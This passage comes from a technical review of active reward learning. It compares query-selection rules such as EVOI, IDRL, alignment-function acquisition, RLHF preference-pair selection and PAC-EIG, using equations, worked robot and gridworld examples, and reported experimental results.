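REVOIR was ahead by about 0.01 each time. Answering without any questions scored 0.4948, and a model that had seen the correct answer and only reworded it scored 0.6194, so the lead is about 9% of the available range. It is also small compared with the noise, since REIGN's score fell by 0.0165 between two neighbouring word limits. But REVOIR scored higher at all seven limits while asking fewer questions. When users could make corrections, REVOIR was again about 0.01 ahead when both systems used 3.63 questions and corrections, although REIGN reached the highest score, 0.5771, with 6.91 questions and corrections.

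A simpler rule, to keep asking questions until the entropy fell below a tuned threshold, did worse than both. Without corrections, it scored 0.5220 after 3.86 questions.

Two features of the test probably affected the size of the gap. REVOIR chose its questions using a scoring rubric very similar to the final judge's, which helped it target what the judge would reward. A designer without a good measure of success would get less from EVOI. But the prompt for generating interpretations told the model to merge any two that the same answer would satisfy. This removed much of the uncertainty that has no effect on the answer, the kind that information gain wastes questions on. EVOI's advantage could be much larger in a task like the long-Y, where most of what the agent could learn makes no difference to what it should do.

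## Learning only what separates the best candidate policies

A designer can waste fewer questions by measuring information gain on a quantity that affects the choice of policy, instead of on the whole reward. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses the difference in return between two policies that might each be the best.

They illustrate the idea with a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid. The robot has four moves, and it can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two policies could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A learner that tries to learn the whole reward equally well asks about all four foods.

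### From candidate policies to a query

Lindner and colleagues argue against the most obvious target for the learner, the identity of the optimal policy. The learner would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, which is usually impractical. It would also use queries to decide between policies with almost the same return, where a mistake hardly matters.

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) works with a short list of policies. The learner draws a few reward functions from its posterior (five in most of the experiments) and finds an approximately optimal policy for each one, a procedure known as Thompson sampling. These policies form the candidate set $\Pi_c$.

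Write $G(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$, which is uncertain because the reward is. The learner finds the two candidates whose difference in return has the highest entropy:

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c} H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\mid D\big).$$

It then asks the query $q$ whose reply $y$ is most informative about that difference:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q\; I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,y\mid q,D\big),$$

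where $I$ is the information gain. After the reply, the learner updates its posterior, draws new candidates if it can afford to, and repeats. When the queries end, it plans for the average of the remaining rewards. The policy it returns is therefore the Bayes policy, which need not be one of the candidates.

### The Gaussian version

These two steps become simple when the learner models the reward as a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of any group of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the reward is linear in features, the learner needs only the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the weights. Let $v=\mu(\pi_1)-\mu(\pi_2)$ be the difference between the two policies' expected feature counts. The difference in return is then Gaussian, with variance and entropy

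$$\sigma^2 = v^\top\Sigma v,\qquad H = \tfrac12\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big)$$

(here $\pi$ is the number). The pair with the highest entropy is therefore the pair with the highest variance.

Suppose that the reply to a query is a weighted sum of the unknown weights, $y=c^\top w$, plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The standard formula for updating a Gaussian gives the variance after the reply:

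$$\sigma^2_{\text{after}} = v^\top\Sigma v-\frac{(v^\top\Sigma c)^2}{c^\top\Sigma c+\sigma_n^2}.$$

IDRL asks the query that makes this as small as possible. The formula doesn't depend on the reply, so the learner can score a query without considering each possible reply. By contrast, a learner that maximises information about the whole reward chooses the query with the largest $c^\top\Sigma c$ (when all queries are equally noisy), regardless of $v$.

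In the example of the robot carrying plates to a cupboard, one route crosses 6 metres of tile, the other crosses 4 metres of carpet, and both end with a metal strip. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the three penalties are now independent Gaussians, with variances of 16 for the strip, 1 for a metre of tile and 4 for a metre of carpet. With the features in that order, the routes have feature counts $(1,6,0)$ and $(1,0,4)$, so the strip cancels and $v=(0,6,-4)$. The variance of the difference in return is $36\times1+16\times4=100$.

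The robot can ask its owner to rate one crossing of the strip or one metre of either surface, and her ratings have a noise variance of 1.

| Question | Information about the whole reward | Variance of the difference afterwards | Information about the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | 2.04 bits | 100 | 0 bits |
| Carpet | 1.16 bits | 48.8 | 0.52 bits |
| Tile | 0.50 bits | 82 | 0.14 bits |

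IDRL queries the carpet and then the tile, which reduces the variance to 30.8, and it never queries the strip. A learner that maximises information about the whole reward makes two of its first four queries about the strip, including the first.

The robot has to measure information about the difference between the two returns, not about each return. A rating of the strip would reduce the variances of the returns from 52 and 80 to about 37 and 65, but it would reveal nothing about which return is higher.

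A cancelled weight can still be worth asking about if it's correlated with one that matters. Suppose people who worry about the strip also tend to worry about the carpet, so the two penalties have a correlation of 0.5. A question about the strip would then reduce the variance from 100 to about 85.

### What the candidate set adds

The variance does not depend on how far ahead one policy is expected to be. If the two routes have the same expected return, choosing either one has an expected loss of about 4. If the tile route has an expected return 30 higher, choosing it has an expected loss of about 0.004. The table above would be the same in both cases.

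Thompson sampling makes up for this omission. When the tile route leads by 30, or three standard deviations, the carpet route is optimal under only about 0.13% of the sampled rewards. Five samples would include such a reward less than 1% of the time, so the candidate set would usually contain only the tile route, with no other policy to compare it to.

The same happens under belief 1 from the two-action problem, where A's reward is between 3 and 10 and B's is 1. A is optimal under every sampled reward, so the learner can stop at once, although the posterior entropy is 3 bits.

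IDRL ignores fewer useless replies than EVOI does. After two demonstrations of "left" in the cup example, a third has an EVOI of zero but still provides information about the difference in return between the two cupboards, so the robot keeps asking if both are in the candidate set.

### Tests in small environments

Lindner and colleagues used simulated answers in all their experiments and measured regret, the loss of the final policy under the true reward. They mainly compared their method with random queries and with queries chosen for information gain about the whole reward. For numerical ratings, they also tried expected improvement, which is used to find states with a higher reward than any seen so far. Where it was fast enough, they also tried expected policy divergence, which is used to find queries that would change the current policy most.

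In 10 by 10 gridworlds with random walls and ten types of object, each query returned a rating of one state or a comparison of two. IDRL reached lower regret than the alternatives with a limited number of queries. But its estimate of the reward across the whole grid was usually less accurate than theirs, because it didn't query objects that no good policy would visit.

Another environment, Junction, shows why looking for high rewards isn't enough. A corridor splits into two paths, along which the agent drifts back and forth at random. Every state on the lower path gives a reward of 0.8, while the upper path includes a reward above 0.8 but has a lower average. Since the agent can't stay at the best state, it should take the lower path. IDRL compares the paths' returns, while expected improvement focuses on the single highest reward.

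IDRL's advantage over information gain about the whole reward nearly disappeared in a driving simulator, where the learner compared whole trajectories, though IDRL still did best. Lindner and colleagues attribute the small difference to the simplicity of the environment. Its reward has four features and a constant, and the constant cancels from every comparison because all trajectories have the same length. A method aimed at learning the whole reward therefore had few irrelevant queries to make.

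Maximum regret, one of the weaker methods in the driving test, uses policy loss directly. It asks the person to compare two policies, each optimal for a different plausible reward and bad under the other policy's reward. Nils Wilde and his colleagues, who invented the method, had reported better results. Lindner and colleagues could not explain the difference because the original code was not public, so their result is weak evidence against the method.

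### Larger robots

The clearest advantage came in a simulated corridor of 13 cells. A swimming or four-legged robot had to move to a goal cell and stop there, and a simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The reward had 39 weights, three for each cell. These are the regrets after 20 queries, with standard errors:

| Method | Swimmer | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
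| Information about the whole reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, 20 updates of the candidates | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 ± 0.6 | 8 ± 1 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |

Choosing queries for their information about the whole reward did no better here than choosing them at random. With 20 questions and 39 weights, a learner can't learn about every cell, and the alternatives to IDRL spread their questions along the whole corridor. IDRL first asked about clips near the robot's starting position, then about later cells once the robot had learned to move towards them.

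Lindner and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, which they trained on 1,400 comparisons of clips in eight standard tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Averaged over the tasks, IDRL learned good policies faster than random queries or information gain about the whole reward, but the results varied a lot between tasks. IDRL was clearly better in Hopper and about equal in Walker2d. It did worse than random queries in HalfCheetah, even though the researchers had tuned its settings only on that task.

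Part of the variation may come from the pool of possible queries. IDRL could choose clips from its candidate policies as well as its current policy, while the other methods had only the current policy's clips. When Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL without the extra clips, it usually did worse, but it did better in the ordinary Swimmer task. With five random seeds per task, the study provides little evidence about why the method helped in one task and not another.

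IDRL also takes much more computation. In the neural-network experiments, it needed about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 20 for the alternatives. In the corridor, updating the candidates after every query took about 40 hours, while the alternatives needed two or three. The extra computation is reasonable if the answers come from a scarce expert, but hard to justify if answers are easy to get.

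### When the best policy is not a candidate

IDRL assumes that the candidate set contains an optimal policy. If it doesn't, the learner can remove all uncertainty about the candidates without learning whether another policy is better.

Belief 2 from the two-action problem shows how easily this can happen. A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.96 and −100 with probability 0.04, and B gives 0. With five sampled rewards, there is an 82% chance that none includes the −100. The candidate set then contains only A, so the learner has no difference in return to ask about. If it stops when its candidates have no remaining uncertainty, it would stop immediately.

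It would still choose B, because it plans for the average reward. But a perfect answer about A would be worth 0.96, and nothing prompts the learner to query A. Omitting a policy does more harm when that policy would become the best one after a query the learner never makes.

Drawing more samples reduces the risk, but the learner would need 74 to bring the chance of missing the bad payment below 5%, and each sample requires finding an optimal policy. Drawing fresh samples after each query also helps, provided the learner doesn't stop when its candidates agree. With five new samples in each of 20 rounds, the chance of missing the bad payment every time is less than 2%.

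In the corridor, the learner did worse when its candidate set was outdated. When it drew its candidates only once, before receiving any answers, its regret was about three times as high for the swimmer as with 20 updates, and more than five times as high for the four-legged robot. It still did better than the alternatives, but it lost most of its advantage for the four-legged robot.

Lindner and colleagues compare IDRL with RAGE, an algorithm for the related problem of finding the best option in a known list. RAGE starts with the whole list and removes options whose estimated value falls too far behind, whereas IDRL considers a policy only if it performs best under a sampled reward. A designer who worries about rare disasters might prefer RAGE's approach, but it requires a complete list of policies, which doesn't exist for a robot with continuous movements.

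IDRL also learns about only one environment. If the robot moved to a house where only one route crossed a metal strip, it would have learned nothing about metal strips. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be best for learning a reward that works in several environments, and they suggest that a future version could consider a distribution of environments.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

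Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies an alignment function $f(R,R')$, which is high when two rewards lead to similar behaviour. The learner then asks the query after which two rewards drawn independently from its posterior should be most alike:

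$$q^* = \arg\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{y\mid q,D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{R,R'\mid D,y}\big[f(R,R')\big]\Big].$$

Applied literally, this formula would require new samples for every possible reply. Ellis and colleagues show that the learner can reuse the samples it already has:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q\;\sum_y\frac{\mathbb{E}_{R,R'\mid D}\big[P(y\mid q,R)\,P(y\mid q,R')\,f(R,R')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{R''\mid D}\big[P(y\mid q,R'')\big]}.$$

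Each pair of sampled rewards counts in proportion to how probable both rewards make the reply. The learner doesn't need to find an optimal policy for any sampled reward unless $f$ requires it.

The choice of $f$ determines what the learner is uncertain about. Suppose $f$ is 1 if the two rewards are identical and 0 otherwise. Its average under belief 1 is then $8\times(1/8)^2=0.125$, and a question that reveals A's reward would raise it to 1. If $f$ is instead 1 whenever the two rewards have the same best action, its average is already 1, so no question can raise it. Information gain about the whole reward is also a special case, in which $f$ is the logarithm of the posterior probability of the first reward and does not depend on the second.

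An alignment function, like entropy, can ignore the size of a loss. Under belief 2, the "same best action" function averages about 0.92 whether the bad payment is −100 or −1,000,000. A designer could instead make $f$ the negative of the loss from acting on one reward when the other is true, but the learner would then have to plan for every sampled reward. Ellis and colleagues raise the same difficulty against maximum regret.

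They tested three alignment functions. One measures how well each reward predicts the choices that the other implies. Another uses EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores differences with no effect on the optimal policy. The third compares the probabilities a Boltzmann-rational person would assign to a set of trajectories under each reward. The comparisons or trajectories that $f$ uses can come from the environment where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a different one.

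The experiments all involved such a move, with simulated answers:

- In a synthetic task with 15 reward weights, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new environment.
- In a feeding task, the learner asked about one model of robot arm and had to learn a reward for another.
- In a text task, it asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and had to judge comments from a philosophy forum.

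The alignment methods learned rewards closer to the true one than information gain did in all three tasks. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85%. They expected each alignment function to do best when they also used it to measure success. This was true in the synthetic task, but in the text task the choice-prediction function did best even on the trajectory measure. They suggest this may result from choosing queries one at a time.

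These comparisons favour the new method because the alignment functions had examples from the new environment, while the information-gain learner did not. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of ignoring irrelevant weights from the benefit of knowing where the reward would be used. A learner that maximised information about the person's choices in the new environment would have been a fairer baseline. Ellis and colleagues also measured how similar the learned and true rewards were, but not how much return a policy trained on the learned reward would collect.

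### Comparisons for language-model reward models

Developers of language models often learn a reward from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model then scores new responses while the language model trains. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists the variance of the predicted reward difference, predictive entropy and expected information gain as common criteria for choosing comparisons, but does not list policy loss.

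*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules for choosing which two responses to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote candidate responses, a rule selected two, and another language model judged which was better. An ensemble of small networks estimated the rewards and their uncertainty. The study then used the comparisons to train a separate reward model and, in another test, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model directly.

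InfoMax selects the pair whose preference probability has the widest confidence interval. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws two rewards and selects the best response under each. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), a new rule, selects the best response under one sampled reward and the worst under another. DeltaUCB, also new, selects the pair that could plausibly have the largest gap in quality. The table gives the improvement over the untrained starting model:

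| Rule | Reward model's benchmark score | Fine-tuned model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| DTS | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 in the first column and 0.008 in the second as insignificant. By that standard, the reward model trained on InfoMax data was better than the one trained on DTS data and about as good as the one trained on random pairs. The language models fine-tuned on InfoMax and DTS data were equally good, but worse than the one fine-tuned on random pairs. DTS often selected two strong responses, which gave the language model little to learn from.

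Melikidze and colleagues conclude that minimising either regret or uncertainty is the wrong goal for collecting preference data. But their "regret" measures the quality of the responses selected during data collection, not the loss of the learner's final policy, so the poor result for DTS is weak evidence about choosing comparisons by policy loss.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from a system that uses reward uncertainty to choose pairs (information-directed exploration). With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the system matched the performance of ordinary offline RLHF using fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000. A larger model simulated the human choices. The system also updated the reward model and the language model continually, and it added a small positive term to each training signal to keep performance from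 collapsing. The tenfold saving therefore comes from the whole system, and how much of it is due to the choice of pairs is unknown.

No published experiment appears to compare information gain directly with policy loss under a reward posterior for this purpose. Training a language model for every sampled reward would take far too much compute, but a smaller test would be feasible. With 30 responses to each prompt and an ensemble of reward estimates, a learner could treat its choice of response as its policy and compute how much that choice would lose under each estimate.

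## Information gain about the reward or about the policy's loss

IDRL measures information about the difference in return between two candidate policies. Bajgar and colleagues instead consider only the policy the learner would follow now, and measure information about where it goes wrong. They call this rule PAC-EIG, short for "probably approximately correct expected information gain". For learners that need to know the reward, they propose a second rule, Reward-EIG, which builds on their workshop paper *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

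Both rules select the state from which a person should give the next demonstration, using the same reward posterior and the same Boltzmann-rational model of the person. They differ only in whether they target information about the reward or about the policy's loss, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of which uncertainty a learner should reduce.

### What each rule measures

Reward-EIG scores a starting state $s$ by the information that a demonstration $\tau$ from there would give about the reward:

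$$\text{Reward-EIG}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid R,s}\big[\log P(\tau\mid R,s)-\log P(\tau\mid s,D)\big].$$

The bracket compares two predictions of the demonstration, one by someone who knows the reward and one by the learner. If the two predictions are always equally good, as in the jail, the learner can't learn anything from the demonstration.

PAC-EIG is for a learner that needs a reliable policy. A policy $\pi$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC if

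$$P\big(L(\pi,R)<\varepsilon\mid D\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $L$ is the loss averaged over the starting states. This is almost the same as Trinh and colleagues' condition for stopping, with $\alpha = 1-\delta$ and the loss left in its original units. In most of learning theory, "probably" refers to the luck of the training data, and the guarantee holds whatever the truth is. In this definition, the guarantee is only as good as the reward posterior.

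The most direct way to find such a policy would be to request the demonstration that leads to the lowest expected loss, which amounts to choosing by expected value of information (EVOI). Bajgar and colleagues reject this as too slow, because it would require planning again for every possible demonstration.

The learner could instead seek information about the policy's total loss, which would take less computation, but this can fail badly. In one example, one action gives a return of 0, and two others give 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which gives which. Each uncertain action has an expected return of −25, so the learner chooses the safe one, and its loss is 50 in either case. Since the learner already knows its loss, no answer can tell it more about that loss, and the rule assigns no value to asking. Yet a reliable answer would raise the return from 0 to 50.

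### Correct, approximately correct or wrong

PAC-EIG avoids this problem by comparing the policy's action with each alternative separately. For an alternative action $a$ in state $s$, let

$$\ell_R(s,a) = \max\big\{0,\;Q_R^*(s,a)-Q_R^*(s,\pi(s))\big\}.$$

This is the immediate regret relative to $a$ alone, not to the best action. In the example, each uncertain action is either 50 better or 100 worse than the safe one, so the learner can learn something about each.

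The learner then sorts each comparison into one of three categories:

$$E_{s,a}=\begin{cases}\text{correct} & \text{if }\ell_R(s,a)=0,\\ \text{approximately correct} & \text{if }0<\ell_R(s,a)<(1-\gamma)\varepsilon,\\ \text{wrong} & \text{if }\ell_R(s,a)\ge(1-\gamma)\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

PAC-EIG is the information that a demonstration would give about all these categories together. Bajgar and colleagues set the threshold $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ to 0.01 in their experiments. With this threshold, a policy action worth 5 is correct relative to an action worth 4, approximately correct relative to one worth 5.004, and wrong relative to one worth 5.3.

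The factor $1-\gamma$ converts a limit on the total loss into a limit for each decision. The total loss is a sum over states,

$$L(\pi,R)=\sum_s\nu_\pi(s)\big[V_R^*(s)-Q_R^*(s,\pi(s))\big],\qquad \nu_\pi(s)=\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi),$$

where $\nu_\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit $s$. These visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. If every decision loses less than 0.01, the total loss is therefore below 0.1.

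While it is asking questions, the learner evaluates the policy that takes, in each state, the action most likely to be optimal. This policy is sensible for choosing questions but can be a bad way to act. In the example above, the safe action is never the best, so this policy would take one of the risky actions instead. The learner chooses its final policy separately.

In the two-action problem, A is always better than B under belief 1. The category is therefore certain to be "correct", and a learner using PAC-EIG has nothing to ask. Under belief 2, A is correct under one candidate reward and wrong under the other, so the category has the same entropy as the reward, no matter how large the possible loss is.

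PAC-EIG thus ignores uncertainty that can't affect the choice, but it also ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold. It can therefore rank questions as policy entropy does. In the earlier example of two states with possible losses of 1 and 100, both measures would rank the question about the state with the possible loss of 1 first, because the better action is less certain there. Using more than three categories wouldn't change this, because information gain depends on the categories' probabilities and not on the size of their losses.

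### Estimating the gain from samples

The learner estimates PAC-EIG from the posterior samples it already has. Each sample gives a full set of Q-values, which the learner uses to work out the categories. It then groups the samples that share the same categories and simulates a demonstration $\tau_i$ from each sample $i$. If $E_i$ is the set of categories for that sample, the estimate from $M$ samples is

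$$\text{PAC-EIG}(s)\approx\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\log P(\tau_i\mid E_i,s)-\log P(\tau_i\mid s)\big].$$

To get the first probability, the learner averages the demonstrator's action probabilities within the group. To get the second, it averages over all the samples. (For a demonstration of several steps, it multiplies the averages for the separate steps. That is an approximation, because an early action can also say something about which member of the group is the true one.)

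A small example has one state with two actions (left and right), a demonstrator with $\beta=1$, and four sampled rewards. The learner's policy goes left, which is the better action under three of the four rewards.

| Sample | Value of right minus value of left | Probability that the demonstrator goes right | Category of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | Correct |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 | Correct |
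| 3 | −1 | 0.27 | Correct |
| 4 | +2 | 0.88 | Wrong |

The learner predicts "right" with probability 0.33. This probability would be 0.15 if it knew that left was correct and 0.88 if it knew that left was wrong. Seeing one action would therefore give about 0.33 bits about whether left is correct. The same action would give 0.37 bits about the reward. The additional 0.04 bits help the learner tell the first three samples apart, but telling them apart can't change its decision to go left.

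This grouping works well with one state but may have no effect in a large environment. A grid with 100 cells and five actions has 400 comparisons, and two sampled rewards belong to the same group only if all 400 categories match. In their largest grid, Bajgar and colleagues used 500 samples per query. With so many comparisons, nearly every sample is probably in its own group early in learning. The average within a group is then the prediction from that one sample, so the estimate of PAC-EIG equals the estimate of Reward-EIG.

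Bajgar and colleagues make a suggestion in the conference proceedings version that would reduce this problem. They propose considering only the categories in states near the demonstration, since decisions far away have little effect on what the demonstrator does. Their aim is to save computing time, but the change would also put more samples in each group.

### Counting how often the policy visits each state

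A policy can be wrong in a state that it almost never reaches, and plain PAC-EIG gives that state the same importance as one the policy visits often. Bajgar and colleagues therefore define a weighted version, νPAC-EIG, which replaces $\ell_R(s,a)$ with $\nu_\pi(s)\,\ell_R(s,a)$ and keeps the same threshold.

This weighting still accounts for good opportunities that the current policy never takes. If a robot avoids a room because it wrongly expects no reward there, every state inside has a weight of zero, but the robot does visit the doorway. Its immediate regret there includes everything it could gain by going in and acting optimally, so it still has a reason to ask what to do at the doorway.

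The three categories fit the weighted version less well. Suppose a shed has a weight of 0.001 and one of its two actions is 3 better than the other, but the robot doesn't know which. Without the weight, the policy's action is equally likely to be correct or wrong, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The weight reduces the loss from a mistake to 0.003, which is below 0.01, so the wrong action now counts as approximately correct, but the uncertainty is still 1 bit. Taken literally, the definition excludes a state only if its weight is exactly zero, and few states have zero weight in a grid where the robot sometimes slips in a random direction. How the program estimates or rounds small weights could therefore make a large difference.

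Merging "correct" and "approximately correct" would solve this, because a mistake in the shed would then not count. Bajgar and colleagues considered this two-category rule and noted that it captures exactly what the PAC standard requires. They kept the middle category because their proof needs a gap between a correct action and a wrong one.

### Why the learner must eventually succeed

A learner using PAC-EIG provably reaches an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC policy after a bounded expected number of demonstrations. One example is an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, where $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, $\beta=4$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

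The proof begins by showing that a risky policy has a risky state. If no policy meets the standard yet, the learner's policy has more than a 10% chance of losing at least 0.1. Whenever it loses that much, it must lose at least 0.01 through its decision in some state, because the discounted visits add up to 10. There are only 100 states to share that 10%, so at least one of them has a probability of at least

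$$\frac{\delta}{|S|}=\frac{0.1}{100}=0.001$$

of an immediate regret of 0.01 or more.

Next comes the information that a demonstration in that state would provide. The policy's action there is the one most likely to be optimal out of four, so it is optimal with a probability of at least 1/4. One of the three alternatives must also have a probability of at least 0.001/3 of being better by 0.01 or more. The demonstrator behaves differently in these two cases. If the policy's action is optimal, she chooses it at least as often as the alternative. If the alternative is better by 0.01, she chooses the alternative at least $e^{0.04}\approx1.04$ times as often. Her choice is therefore evidence, though very weak evidence, about which case is true. Pinsker's inequality, which gives the least information that a difference between two sets of probabilities can carry, turns this into a minimum gain:

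$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\min}=\frac{\delta\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}\approx 8.9\times10^{-10}\text{ nats}.$$

A learner using PAC-EIG picks the most informative state, so it gains at least this much from each query.

Finally, the learner can't go on gaining information forever. The policy may change as it learns, so the proof counts the categories for every action the policy might take. Each of the 100 states has 4 such actions with 3 alternatives each, which makes 1,200 comparisons. The uncertainty about a comparison with three possible results is at most $\ln3\approx1.1$ nats, so the total is at most 1,318 nats. Dividing the total by the minimum gain gives the bound:

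$$\frac{1{,}318}{8.9\times10^{-10}}\approx1.5\times10^{12}\text{ queries}.$$

At one query per second, that would take about 47,000 years. The learner in the experiment with 100 cells needed about 50 queries. (Its grid had five actions, for which the bound is 9 trillion. The formula in the proceedings version differs slightly and gives about 150 billion queries for four actions.)

### What the bound is good for

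This number is so large partly because actions with similar values are hard to tell apart. When two actions differ in value by only 0.01 and $\beta=4$, the demonstrator chooses the better one with probability 0.51. A learner would need about 4,100 answers in that single state to cut its chance of picking the worse action to 10%. The bound has to cover priors under which every important difference is this small. In the experiment, however, rewards differed by several units from cell to cell. When one action is better by 1, the demonstrator chooses the worse one only 0.018 times as often as the better one, so a single answer is nearly enough to tell which is better.

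However, the number is this large mostly because the proof assumes the least favourable case at every step and assumes that every later query is as uninformative as the worst one possible. With a perfect demonstrator, for whom $\beta$ is infinite, one answer in each of the 100 states would be enough to find an optimal policy, but the formula still gives 2.3 billion queries. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight.

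They value the theorem mainly because it shows that the learner won't get stuck. As long as the policy falls short of the standard, some state is still informative to ask about, and the rule will find it. Action entropy lacks this guarantee, as the jail example shows, and so does ActiveVaR, as the lift example shows. With PAC-EIG, the robot in the lift would ask about one of the two floors, where a 3% chance of a serious mistake leaves about 0.19 bits to learn.

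Doubling the number of states quadruples the bound, and halving $\delta$ doubles it. Halving $\varepsilon$ nearly quadruples the bound when $\varepsilon$ is small.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer PAC-EIG to Reward-EIG, though. Once the policy is fixed, the reward determines all the categories, so a demonstration provides at least as much information about the reward as about the categories. So until the PAC standard is met, a learner using Reward-EIG can also gain at least the minimum from each query. If there are finitely many candidate rewards, the total it can gain is limited too, so by the same argument it will eventually meet the standard.

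The theorem differs from the experiments in two more ways. The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact information gain of each query, but an estimate from a few hundred samples can't detect a gain of a billionth of a nat. The proof also covers the unweighted rule. With weights and the same threshold, a policy could lose almost 0.01 in each of 100 states, for a total of nearly 1 instead of 0.1. For the first step of the proof to hold for νPAC-EIG, the threshold would have to be $\varepsilon/|S|$, or 0.001 in this example.

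### Two random gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the rules in two kinds of random gridworld, with 16 runs in each. Every cell had its own reward, drawn from a normal distribution with most values between −10 and 10. The learner used that same distribution as its prior and knew the true $\beta$, so its posterior was correct. About a fifth of the cells ended the task, including the 10% of cells with the highest rewards. Each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random action.

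The grids differed in where the task could start. In a 10 by 10 grid with $\beta=4$, it started in one of two randomly chosen cells. In an 8 by 8 grid with $\beta=2$, it could start anywhere with equal probability. Reading the rules' results side by side gives this picture:

| | Two possible starts (10 by 10) | Any start (8 by 8) |
|---|---|---|
| νPAC-EIG or PAC-EIG | Weighted version reached zero true loss by query 50 | About equal to Reward-EIG |
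| Reward-EIG | Higher loss than the weighted version | About equal to PAC-EIG |
| ActiveVaR | Higher loss than the weighted version | About equal to both |

In the larger grid, each query returned the demonstrator's action in one cell. After 50 queries, which covered at most half of the 100 cells, the learner using νPAC-EIG had a true loss of zero and met the PAC standard with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did about equally well at reducing the entropy of the reward posterior, but both left the policy with a higher loss.

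The proceedings version of the paper credits this success to PAC-EIG. In the revised version, Bajgar and colleagues attribute it to νPAC-EIG, add that plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, and conclude that the weighting made the difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence for telling the learner where its policy will go, but it provides no evidence that information about loss is better than information about the reward when neither is weighted. The plain version may have done no better because its estimate was nearly the same as Reward-EIG's, for the reason given above.

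In the smaller grid, the two information rules, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG, reduced the posterior entropy and the true loss more than querying by policy entropy, by action entropy or at random. ActiveVaR roughly matched them. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG performed alike on both measures, so a learner that tried only to learn the reward also ended up with a good policy, and one that tried only to reduce its policy's loss also learned about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues repeated the test with demonstrations of up to five steps and again found little difference between the two rules.

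### Why the starting states matter

With only two possible starts, a good policy follows a few routes and rarely leaves them. A cell off these routes may be reachable only if the robot slips twice in particular directions. Each slip has a probability of 0.02, so the robot gets there about four times in 10,000 attempts. A mistake that reduces the return by 3 in that cell adds about 0.001 to the expected loss, while the same mistake on a route could add nearly 3.

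Yet the demonstrator's action would be about equally informative in either cell. Reward-EIG scores the two cells similarly because it weights information about all rewards equally. Plain PAC-EIG does too, because it counts a wrong decision the same wherever it occurs. ActiveVaR computes the loss from each cell as if the task began there, so it also leaves out how unlikely the robot is to reach that cell. All three rules therefore use queries on cells that hardly matter, which would explain why they lagged.

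When the task can start anywhere in an 8 by 8 grid, each cell has a 1 in 64 chance of being the starting point. A mistake that loses 3 units of reward in any cell then adds at least 0.047 to the expected loss, and a few such mistakes push it above 0.1. The learner therefore needs a good action in almost every cell, so it has to learn about rewards almost everywhere. Learning the reward and reducing the loss then require nearly the same queries.

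The two experiments don't completely isolate this effect, since the grids also differed in size and in the demonstrator's rationality. The comparison of νPAC-EIG with the plain version is better evidence, because both ran in the same grid. Testing a weighted form of ActiveVaR could have shown whether information about the loss adds anything once a rule takes the starting states into account.

A uniform start also doesn't guarantee that the two measures will agree. In these grids, every cell had an independent reward, and few rewards were irrelevant to decisions. If the grid had included many metal strips that every route had to cross, or many states where the best action was already clear, a learner using Reward-EIG could have used queries on them wherever the task began.

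### From grids to a spacecraft

All these rules need samples of Q-values, but Markov chain sampling is too slow for tasks with many continuous variables. QVIRL (Bajgar and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning Conference, August 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a neural network.

For any state and action, the network gives a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal Q-value. It also gives a short list of numbers from which the program calculates how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. The rewards then follow from

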